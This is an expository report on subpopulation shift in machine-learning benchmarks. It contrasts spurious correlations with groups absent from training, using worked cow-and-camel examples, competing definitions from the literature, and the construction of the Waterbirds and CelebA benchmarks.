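# Subpopulation shift in machine-learning benchmarks: groups absent from training and how they differ from spurious correlation

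## Groups, attributes and labels in training and test data

Subpopulation shift is a difference in the proportions of recognisable kinds of example between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which it is later tested or used. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses the term in its wide sense, which covers both kinds that are rare in training but common later and kinds that are absent from training but appear later. Under such a shift, a model can score well overall and still fail on one kind of example, either because the training data contain a misleading association or because they contain no examples of that kind.

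### A classifier and its data

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". The correct class for $x$ is its label, $y$. Developers usually divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters, and the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, such as when to stop or which of several trained models to keep. They use the test set only to score the model.

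Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It needs a loss function $\ell$, which is large when the prediction is badly wrong, and it looks for the $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training weights every example equally, so a kind of example that makes up 2% of the data gets 2% of the weight. This is reasonable if the training and test examples come from one well-shuffled pile, because the test set then has the same 2%. But Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers do this shuffling and nature does not. Their example is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the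 training and test sets would hold a similar blend of writers. This makes the two sets more alike, but it also discards the information about what changes from one writer to the next.

### Two animals, three backgrounds

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image tagger, returned for three photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For the third photograph, also by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

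The three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, and no classifier in that paper was trained to tell cows from camels. That example comes from a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which most of the cows in a training set stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network gets its low training loss by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same explanation, that detecting grass is a successful strategy if most training cows stand on grassland. It also describes the converse mistake, in which a network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

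We now add a third background, snow, which appears in no training image. The background is an attribute, a property of an example other than its class. A group is a subset of the data, usually the examples that share one class and one attribute value, so two classes and three backgrounds make six groups. For each group, the table gives the number of images in a training set of 1,000 and the accuracy of an ERM classifier on new images from that group. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

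| | Grass | Sand | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 480 training images; 98% correct | 20 training images; 55% correct | 0 training images; 70% correct |
| **Camel** | 20 training images; 60% correct | 480 training images; 97% correct | 0 training images; 40% correct |

Cows on sand and camels on grass are rare groups, with only a few training examples. The two snow groups are absent groups, with test examples but no training examples. Snow is an unseen attribute value because it appears in no training image. If the twenty camels on grass were removed from the training set, that group would also be absent, but as a missing combination, because camels and grass would still appear separately.

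A classifier with two classes must assign a snowy picture to one of them, and nothing in the training data determines which it will tend to predict. In the snow column it tends to predict "cow", but another training run might produce the opposite tendency.

### Why the average misleads

A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right on 960 of the 1,000 training images, or 96%. The hypothetical classifier in the table is better than this rule, but a test set with the same mix of groups as the training set would hardly show the difference, because the classifier's average accuracy there is 95.9%.

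The usual corrective is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups in the test set. If the test set holds only the four groups on grass and sand, worst-group accuracy is 55%, for cows on sand. If the test set also includes snow, it drops to 40%, for camels on snow, even though the classifier is the same. A worst-group score therefore means little without the list of groups it covers. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this dependence explicit by defining the measure over the groups "represented in the test data".

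*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict measure, adjusted accuracy, alongside worst-group accuracy. Adjusted accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, which equals the overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group. The average over all six groups here is 70%. Pan, Wang and colleagues prefer adjusted accuracy for their derivations because it is smooth, whereas worst-group accuracy has no derivative at points where a different group becomes the worst one.

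Real gaps can be as wide as the invented ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks by ERM on three datasets that have since become standard:

- On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the attribute is the background, average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy 60.0%.
- On CelebA, photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour with gender as the attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.
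- On MultiNLI, pairs of sentences in which negation words tend to accompany contradictions, they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran ERM on the same three datasets with their own tuning and got worst-group accuracies of 69.1%, 57.6% and 66.4%. The gap remained, but these results suggest that its size depends a good deal on training and model selection.

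In the 2019 results, the networks trained with ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, which complicates the explanation that ERM simply neglects small groups. The networks had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, the smallest group in Waterbirds, but still did badly on new images from that group. A large network can memorise a few exceptions without learning anything from them that generalises, so neither its training accuracy nor its average test accuracy reveals the failure.

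### Training and test data as mixtures

The six cells can be written as a formula. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$: all the pictures one might take of a cow on sand, with their probabilities. Then the training data and the test data are two blends of the same ingredients:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{g} \beta_g P_g.$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are the group proportions in the training data, and $\beta_g$ are the proportions in the test data. Each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one. In the example, $\alpha_g$ is 0.48 each for cows on grass and camels on sand, 0.02 for each of the two rare groups, and 0 for each of the two snow groups. A balanced test set has $\beta_g = 1/6$ for every group. Rudner and colleagues give the proportions in CelebA, a real dataset, as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond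 men and 1% blond men.

The notation assumes that group proportions may change while the distribution within each group stays fixed, as *ProME* (2026), a paper on group-robust training, states explicitly. For example, cows on sand look the same in the training and test sets, but one set contains more of them. Real data will often violate this assumption slightly, perhaps because of a new camera or a different season, and then the formula describes only part of the shift.

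Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss of $f$ on group $g$. The expected loss on the test data is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$, a weighted average. Whoever trains the model usually does not know $\beta$, so a cautious aim is to do well under the least favourable $\beta$. That sounds like a search over infinitely many blends. It is much simpler, because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. The least favourable blend is therefore a single group, and the aim becomes the worst-group objective that Sagawa and colleagues use and Yang and colleagues take over:

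$$f^* = \arg\min_f \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

That expectation can't be computed exactly, so in practice one replaces it with the average loss over the training examples of group $g$. An absent group has no such examples. Training for the worst group can therefore reduce the loss on cows on sand, but it can't account for the loss on camels on snow, which are absent from the training data, even though the objective as written includes them.

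### One name for several things

The mixture notation is common property by now, but the name "subpopulation shift" is not. Yang and colleagues use it in the wide sense and distinguish four basic kinds, which real datasets often combine:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a class in training and not in the test data, as grass goes with cows.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, as when few photographs of either animal show sand.
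- Class imbalance: one class is much rarer, as when the training set has ninety cows for every ten camels.
- Attribute generalisation: the test data contain attributes that are missing from training, such as snow.

Their description of the last kind suggests an unseen attribute value, but their test for it is broader. They check whether any subpopulation in the test set is absent from training, so a missing combination also counts. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) repeats the four kinds and keeps the narrower wording, "previously unseen attribute values". Rudner and colleagues follow the same taxonomy but describe only the first three kinds, which are the ones their benchmarks contain. Pan and colleagues define the shift by group proportions alone, and their model allows a group's proportion in training to be zero.

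Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift*, used the term much more narrowly. In their benchmarks the training and test subpopulations are disjoint, so a model trained on poodles and terriers must recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. Although the title refers to subpopulation shift in general, they call this a less studied form of it and mention in a footnote that their method could also produce milder shifts in which only the frequencies change.

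*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, divides data into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions differ. If the test domains are all new, the problem is domain generalisation, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. Groups absent from training therefore fall under domain generalisation in WILDS, with two qualifications.

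Domain generalisation requires that no test domain occur in training. A test set with all six cow and camel groups includes some that occur in training and some that don't, so it fits neither this definition nor that of subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues allow for similar hybrids, such as their satellite-image dataset, which combines new years with regions that occur in training.

The other qualification concerns combinations missing from training. If the domains are backgrounds, deleting the images of camels on grass still leaves grass as a training domain, so no domain is missing. However, the content of the grass domain has changed, and the WILDS formulation assumes it is fixed. Treating each pair of class and background as its own domain solves this problem, because camels on grass then becomes an unseen domain.

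Recent papers define subpopulation shift in different ways. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) defines it as over- or under-representation of subgroups and treats spurious correlation as one of its consequences. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reserves the term for spurious features that correlate with the label, and contrasts it with domain shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses it to mean only a change in the proportions of the classes, and places spurious correlation under "mechanism shift", a change in what the inputs of a given class look like. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, note that definitions differ between benchmarks and call their own subject subtype robustness. Their unseen subtypes are "absent from training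 rather than merely rare".

Applied to the cows and camels, with equal numbers of each animal in both sets, the definitions sort the same two changes as follows.

| Source | Cows on sand: 2% of training, one sixth of test | Snow: none of training, one third of test |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Subpopulation shift (spurious correlation) | Subpopulation shift (attribute generalisation) |
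| Santurkar and colleagues | A milder subpopulation shift, outside their benchmarks | Subpopulation shift |
| Koh and colleagues | Subpopulation shift | Domain generalisation |
| *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* | Subpopulation shift | Domain shift |
| *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* | Mechanism shift | Mechanism shift |

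Two papers can therefore both report progress on "subpopulation shift" without having any test condition in common. It is useful to distinguish groups that appear in the training data in misleading proportions from groups that are absent from it. The mixture formula supports this distinction. Multiplying the loss on each group by $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ makes the training data stand in for the test data. For cows on sand the factor is about 8.3, so reweighting is possible, but the result depends heavily on twenty photographs. Camels on snow are absent from training, so $\alpha_g = 0$ and the factor is undefined.

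## How an absent group differs from a misleading correlation

The zero that leaves $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ undefined for an absent group also limits the usual explanation of spurious correlation. To see where it comes in, take a new training set of 1,000 images, with rounder numbers than before:

| | Grass | Sand | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| **Camel** | 50 | 450 | 0 |

The background-only rule, which predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, labels 900 of these images (90%) correctly. It gets two of the four groups in training entirely right and the other two entirely wrong, so its accuracy is 50% if the groups count equally, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The rule doesn't assign a label to snow, so it would need an added prediction to classify those images.

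A real model usually does better than this rule in its worst group, but the gap can still be large. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated data with the same proportions, two groups at 45% each and two at 5% each, and tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that classifies table rows by comparing them with labelled examples. On a test set with equal groups, the average group accuracy was about 66% and the lowest was about 31%.

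### Three factors in a prediction

Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, the parts that determine the class whatever the attribute, and one or more attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

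The first factor compares how common these core features are within class $y$ with how common they are overall. Yang and colleagues call it pointwise mutual information, although that term strictly refers to its logarithm. They assume that this factor stays the same between training and test, so any shift must come from the other two. The attribute term compares how common the attribute is within the class with how common it is overall, among inputs with the same core features. The class term is the class's share of the data.

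With several attributes, the middle factor becomes a product of ratios, one per attribute, if the attributes are independent of each other both overall and within each class. An attribute that is independent of the class has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the product.

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal is equally likely to be a cow or a camel. The first factor is then 1 for both classes. If the animal is on grass, the attribute term for "cow" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, because 90% of the training cows are on grass but only 50% of all training images are. Multiplying this by the class term, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.9 for "cow". In a test set where both animals are equally common on grass, the attribute term is 1 and the correct probability is 0.5.

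For sharper pictures it is easier to compare the two classes directly, because the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid x)}{P(\text{camel} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{cow})}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{camel})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid \text{cow}, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid \text{camel}, x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})}.$$

Assume that, within each class, the background is unrelated to how the animal looks. On sand the middle ratio is then 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. The classifier labels a cow on sand "cow" only if its core features are more than nine times as likely for a cow as for a camel. A clear side view easily meets that threshold, but a distant animal half hidden by a dune may not.

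The formula also implies that the background can't mislead a classifier when the core features leave no doubt about the class. Knowing the class then adds nothing to knowing the core features, so the attribute term for the correct class is exactly 1. Spurious correlation harms predictions when the core features are ambiguous or the model extracts them poorly. The second case may well be more common in practice, since ordinary training doesn't force a network to extract the core features as well as the formula assumes.

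### The conditions for the four shifts

Yang and colleagues define their four basic shifts by what happens to the attribute and class terms.

| Shift | In training | In test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
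| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalisation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for every unseen $a$ | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0$ for every $a$ |

The sign $\gg$ means "much greater than" but has no set threshold, so the first three conditions are matters of degree. In the cow and camel data, grass has probability 0.9 among cows and 0.5 overall. Most people would call this a spurious correlation if the test data lack the association between cows and grass.

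Yang and colleagues infer from the condition for attribute imbalance that a model will be less confident on the rarer attribute value. With exact probabilities, this follows only if the rarity differs between the classes. If 95% of the cows and 95% of the camels are on grass, the attribute term is 0.95/0.95 on grass and 0.05/0.05 on sand, which both equal 1. A rare background is a problem mainly because the model has few pictures of it to learn from, and a formula written in true probabilities leaves that out.

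The condition for attribute generalisation does not specify whether the probability must be zero for every class, as with snow, or for only one, as with a missing combination.

### Why the formula has no value for snow

For an unseen attribute value, the numerator of the attribute term is zero for both classes. The denominator is an average of those numerators:

$$P(a \mid x_{\text{core}}) = \sum_{y} P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})\, P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}) = 0.$$

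The attribute term is therefore 0/0. Comparing the two classes directly doesn't help, because the ratio of snowy cows to snowy camels is also 0/0. The left-hand side, $P(y \mid x)$, is undefined too, because it is conditional on an input that never occurs under the training distribution. This conclusion follows from Yang and colleagues' formula and condition, though they don't draw it themselves.

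The factorisation explains how training proportions bias predictions among the backgrounds that occur in training, but it doesn't give the direction or size of the error on snow. *Change is Hard* summarises the four shifts in a way that is consistent with this reading. It lists an effect on the predicted probabilities for each of the first three, but for attribute generalisation it lists only the task of generalising to unseen values.

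If the training data contains no snowy pictures, a network's prediction for one depends on how the fitted function happens to extend beyond that data. This extension depends on the network's architecture, initial parameters and pretraining.

The result is different when only a combination is missing. If the fifty camels on grass are removed from the training set, grass still occurs with cows. For a blurred animal on grass, the attribute term for "camel" is now zero divided by a positive number, so the formula gives "camel" a probability of exactly 0, which is wrong if the test set contains camels on grass. If the animal is clearly a camel, the formula again gives 0/0, which is undefined, because no training image combines those core features with grass.

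### Measuring correlation and absence separately

To compare datasets, Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by normalised mutual information:

$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and $I(A;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. The measure runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association. In the example, the class and the background each have an entropy of 1 bit. Once the background is known, the two classes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The reduction is 0.53 bits, and because both original entropies are 1 bit, the normalised value is 0.53.

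Now suppose that each of the four groups on grass and sand has 250 images. The background no longer predicts the class, so the background-only rule is right half the time and the normalised mutual information falls to 0. But the training set still has no images on snow, so removing the misleading correlation has added no information about what cows and camels look like there.

For imbalance, Yang and colleagues use normalised entropy, with the same formula for classes and attributes:

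$$\text{norm}\,H(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log |\text{supp}(Y)|}.$$

The denominator depends on how many values can occur, and a result of 1 means that they are all equally common. For the background, the result therefore depends on which values are listed as possible. Grass and sand are equally common in the training set, so the measure is 1 if only those two are listed. If snow is also listed, it falls to 0.63. Because snow is absent from the training set, someone who computes the measure from that data alone will report perfect balance.

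The measure for attribute generalisation is much cruder. It is an indicator, which is 1 if any group in the test set is absent from training and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{unseen} = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, g : \beta_g > 0 \text{ and } \alpha_g = 0\right].$$

The measure has the same value whether one test group among hundreds is absent from training or all of them are. Computing it also requires a list of the groups in the test set, since the training set alone doesn't show which groups are missing.

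Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separate the two problems in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* by splitting the joint distribution of class $y$ and attribute $a$ into $p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$. Spurious correlation changes $p(y \mid a)$, the mix of classes at a given attribute value, while rare and unseen attribute values change $p(a)$. They treat unseen data as a special case of scarce data, but also require at least two values of the attribute, such as grass and sand, to occur in training, so that the model has a chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter.

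Under their definitions, a missing combination is an extreme case of spurious correlation rather than unseen data. Without the fifty camels on grass, $p(\text{grass})$ is still positive, but $p(\text{camel} \mid \text{grass})$ is zero. Yang and colleagues' indicator counts the same combination as an absent group.

### What the training data can identify

The data can in principle identify everything about a rare group, and more images will bring the estimates closer to the truth. To make the four groups on grass and sand count equally, each image in the two large groups gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and each image in the two small ones a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. The 50 photographs of cows on sand then carry a quarter of the total weight. By the usual approximation for weighted samples, the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. The estimate is less precise,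 but it still targets the right quantity. The snow groups have no training images, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and the weight is undefined.

In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, scarcity reduced how much a group's own examples contributed to TabPFN's predictions. TabPFN classifies a new row by a weighted vote of labelled examples. The median share of the vote from the row's own group was 0.97 for majority-group rows but 0.23 for minority-group rows, so the model classified minority-group rows largely from other groups' examples. An absent group has no labelled examples, so its share would be zero.

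Missing combinations are a harder case, but the data can sometimes identify them. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study test sets that contain new combinations of familiar classes and attributes and no new individual values. They assume that the class and the attribute each make a separate contribution, called an energy, to how likely an image is:

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\left(-E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a)\right).$$

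A low energy means that the image fits the class or background well, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Because the energies add, the absent camels on grass can be pieced together from three groups that do occur:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{camel, grass}) = \log p(x \mid \text{camel, sand}) - \log p(x \mid \text{cow, sand}) + \log p(x \mid \text{cow, grass}) + \text{constant}.$$

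Subtracting cows on sand from camels on sand removes the sand and leaves the difference between a camel and a cow. Adding this difference to cows on grass gives camels on grass. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four overlapping clouds of points centred at the corners of a square. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on three of the clouds learns three decision regions and misclassifies points from the fourth, but using the additive structure recovers the missing cloud's position.

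The general rule represents each group as a list of zeros and ones. If the entries stand for cow, camel, grass and sand, in that order, a cow on grass is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a camel on grass is (0, 1, 1, 0). The training data identify an absent group if its list is a weighted sum of the training groups' lists, with weights that may be negative but must sum to one. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all such groups the discrete affine hull. They also prove that outside the hull, their assumption and the training data together don't determine the answer.

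With one class and one attribute, the definition gives a simple way to check whether a missing combination is in the hull. The classes go in one column and the backgrounds in another, and a line joins each pair that occurs in training. The combination is in the hull exactly when a chain of lines connects its class to its background. After camels on grass are deleted, they are still in the hull because a chain runs from camel to sand to cow to grass.

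The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the number needed for training grows much more slowly. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, Mahajan and colleagues show that about $2c(md + d\log d)$ randomly chosen combinations suffice to cover all $d^m$ with probability above $1 - 1/c$. Five attributes with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and the formula gives about 1,500 for a 90% chance of covering them all. The theorem requires $d$ to be large, so this figure is only a rough guide.

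This depends on the energies being additive. If camels on grass tend to lie down, and no other group does, then class and background interact in a way that can't be learned from the other three groups. The additivity assumption matters only for camels on grass, and it can't be tested there because the training data contain no examples of them.

Snow is outside the hull because every training list would have a zero in the position for snow, and any weighted sum of zeros is zero. A classifier that uses the animal's shape everywhere has the same training loss as one that uses shape on grass and sand but answers "camel" whenever the ground is white, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Preferring the first requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that shape stays informative on a new background. This assumption is very reasonable, and balanced data on grass and sand make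 it easier for a model to rely on shape, but they don't prove the assumption.

### Perfect correlation

Suppose the training set has only 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, while the test set has all four combinations of animal and background. This perfect correlation is both a spurious correlation and a case of absent groups. Background predicts class without exception in training but not in the test set, and cows on sand and camels on grass appear only in the test set. The normalised mutual information between background and class in training is 1, and so is the indicator for unseen groups.

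In such a training set, the 500 images with cows are the same 500 images with grass. A classifier that sorts by animal gets the same score as one that sorts by ground, and no amount of data from the same source will separate them. The additive assumption doesn't help either, because the only lines run from cow to grass and from camel to sand. No chain connects cow to sand, so the hull contains only the two training groups. A single missing combination is therefore a much milder problem than the two missing combinations that perfect correlation creates.

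Even a few exceptions make reweighting possible in principle. With 499 images in each large group and one in each small group, the normalised mutual information is 0.98, hardly less than 1. But the indicator is now 0, because every group occurs in training, and each exceptional image has a balancing weight of 250, which is defined but nearly useless. Measures of correlation barely change between one exception and none, although reweighting becomes impossible when there are none.

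Kim and colleagues prove a related result for a binary class and a binary spurious feature. They mix a subpopulation in which the feature always agrees with the class, with weight $\rho$, and one in which it never does. The correlation is then $2\rho - 1$, or 0.8 for the proportions in the cow and camel example. If average-loss training gives the two subpopulations equal loss at $\rho = 1/2$, the gap between their losses never narrows as $\rho$ increases. The result covers $1/2 \le \rho < 1$. At $\rho = 1$ the second subpopulation drops out of the training objective, so all predictors with the same loss on the first are tied, whatever their loss on the second.

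### How far the loss can move

Kim and colleagues also bound the effect of a change in proportions on a fixed model. With $R_g$ for its expected loss on group $g$, as before, the difference between test and training loss is

$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}} = d_{\text{TV}}(\beta, \alpha)\,\left(R_{\max} - R_{\min}\right) A, \qquad d_{\text{TV}}(\beta, \alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |\beta_g - \alpha_g|.$$

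The distance $d_{\text{TV}}$, called total variation, is the share of the data that has to move from some groups to others to turn the training proportions into the test proportions. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest group losses. The number $A$ lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the weight moves towards groups with higher losses. The reasoning is short. Whatever weight some groups gain, others lose. The groups that gain it have an average loss of at most $R_{\max}$, and the groups that lose it have an average loss of at least $R_{\min}$. The loss therefore can't change by more than the share that moves times the range:

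$$|R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}| \leq d_{\text{TV}}(\beta, \alpha)\,\left(R_{\max} - R_{\min}\right).$$

The background-only rule meets the bound exactly. Going from groups of 450, 50, 50 and 450 images to equal groups moves 40% of the data. The rule's error rate is 0 in two groups and 1 in the other two, a range of 1, so the bound is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Its overall error rate rises by that amount, from 10% to 50%.

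The proof doesn't require every group to have a positive weight in training, so formally the bound also covers snow. But nobody can calculate it, because $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are taken over all groups, including those on which no one has observed the model's loss. A better classifier might have an error rate of 5% in each of the four groups on grass and sand. The range across these groups is zero, which would suggest that changes in proportions are harmless. But if the test set has all six groups in equal numbers, the error rate on the snowy third could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the overall error rate anything from about 3% to 37%.

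An error rate can't exceed 1, so the range can't either, and the bound reduces to the distance between the proportions, here 0.57. The losses that networks minimise in training usually have no upper limit, because a confident wrong answer can produce an arbitrarily large loss. One unobserved group is then enough to make the bound infinite. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data lacks the same groups, so it can't be used to measure the loss on them.

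### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, make a similar distinction under different names. They consider the features of an input that don't cause its label, such as the background, and divide them into two sets. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets, training or test, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. With $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, they define

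$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift measures how much probability falls on feature values that appear in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift measures how much the class probabilities change for feature values that appear in both. The square root gives little weight to values that are very rare in either dataset. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The definitions assume that each class is as common in training as in test, which is true throughout the cow and camel example.

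With three backgrounds, the integrals become sums that are easy to work out by hand. The table gives these sums for several training sets, with the groups in each test set equally common. It lists the training counts in the order cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

| Training images | Test groups | Normalised mutual information | Absent groups? | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
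|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450, 50, 50, 450 | Four, without snow | 0.53 | No | 0.40 | 0 |
| 450, 50, 50, 450 | Six, with snow | 0.53 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | Six, with snow | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.17 |
| 250, 250, 0, 500 | Four, without snow | 0.34 | Yes | 0.28 | 0 |
| 500, 0, 0, 500 | Four, without snow | 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues classify shifts by feature values rather than groups, so snow counts as diversity shift whether or not there is also a correlation. The missing combinations in the last two rows don't count, even though groups are absent, because grass and sand both occur in training. Perfect correlation is therefore purely a correlation shift, as it would be for Wiles and colleagues. A background that occurs in training but not in the test set also adds to diversity shift, even though no test group is absent from training.

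*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses this division, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input doesn't. For example, a cow in snow should still be labelled "cow", but the model has no training examples of cows in snow.

Real datasets don't come with a list of backgrounds, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities. They train a network to distinguish training examples from test examples, given each input and its label. They then estimate the density of each dataset in the network's learned feature space, and assign to $\mathcal{S}$ the regions where the product of the two densities is close to zero. Because the product need not be exactly zero, $\mathcal{S}$ can include very rare kinds of example as well as absent ones. The method also needs a sample of the test data, so it can describe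 a shift only once such data are available.

One kind of shift dominates in most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured. Diversity shift dominates in Terra Incognita, with its camera-trap photographs from new locations, and in the WILDS tumour slides from new hospitals. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, where digits are red or green and the link between colour and label reverses in the test set, and in a modified version of CelebA. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet photograph collection, looks virtually the same as the original, but networks do worse on it, and they found a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

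## How benchmarks for spurious correlation are built

A benchmark for spurious correlation needs an attribute that correlates with the class in the training data, and enough test examples that break the correlation to score them separately. Researchers have built such datasets by pasting images together, searching existing collections for a correlation, selecting examples to create one, and generating images.

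### Waterbirds, step by step

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by combining images from two collections. CUB contains photographs of birds, each with a species label and a mask marking the bird's pixels, and Places contains photographs of scenes.

1. They labelled a bird "waterbird" if its species is a seabird, such as a gull or puffin, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe. Every other species became a "landbird".
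2. They cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.
3. In the training set, they gave 95% of the waterbirds a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background. The remaining 5% of each class got the opposite background.
4. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on each background.

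The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

The background depends on the bird's class but not on its other features. The earlier calculations for cows and camels had to assume this kind of independence, but here it holds by construction.

All four groups in Waterbirds occur in training, and the test set uses the same kinds of scene. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model ignores a familiar background. It doesn't test how the model would handle an unfamiliar one, such as a car park behind a gull.

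Because the test set is split evenly, a plain average over its images would give exceptions far more weight than they have in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. The 97.3% average for ERM is weighted this way. They also point out that the usual validation set, a random slice of the training data, would be skewed and make tuning for the worst group noisier.

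### Correlations found or selected in existing data

The correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA was already present in the photographs, which Sagawa and colleagues used with their official split. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The CelebA test set isn't balanced because Sagawa and colleagues could not produce more photographs of blond men, although they could produce more images of waterbirds on land. Hair color and gender are therefore correlated in the test set as well as in training, and only scoring each group separately removes the correlation's effect on the score. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, they appear in fewer than 200 of its 19,962 photographs, and the worst-group score often depends on those few.

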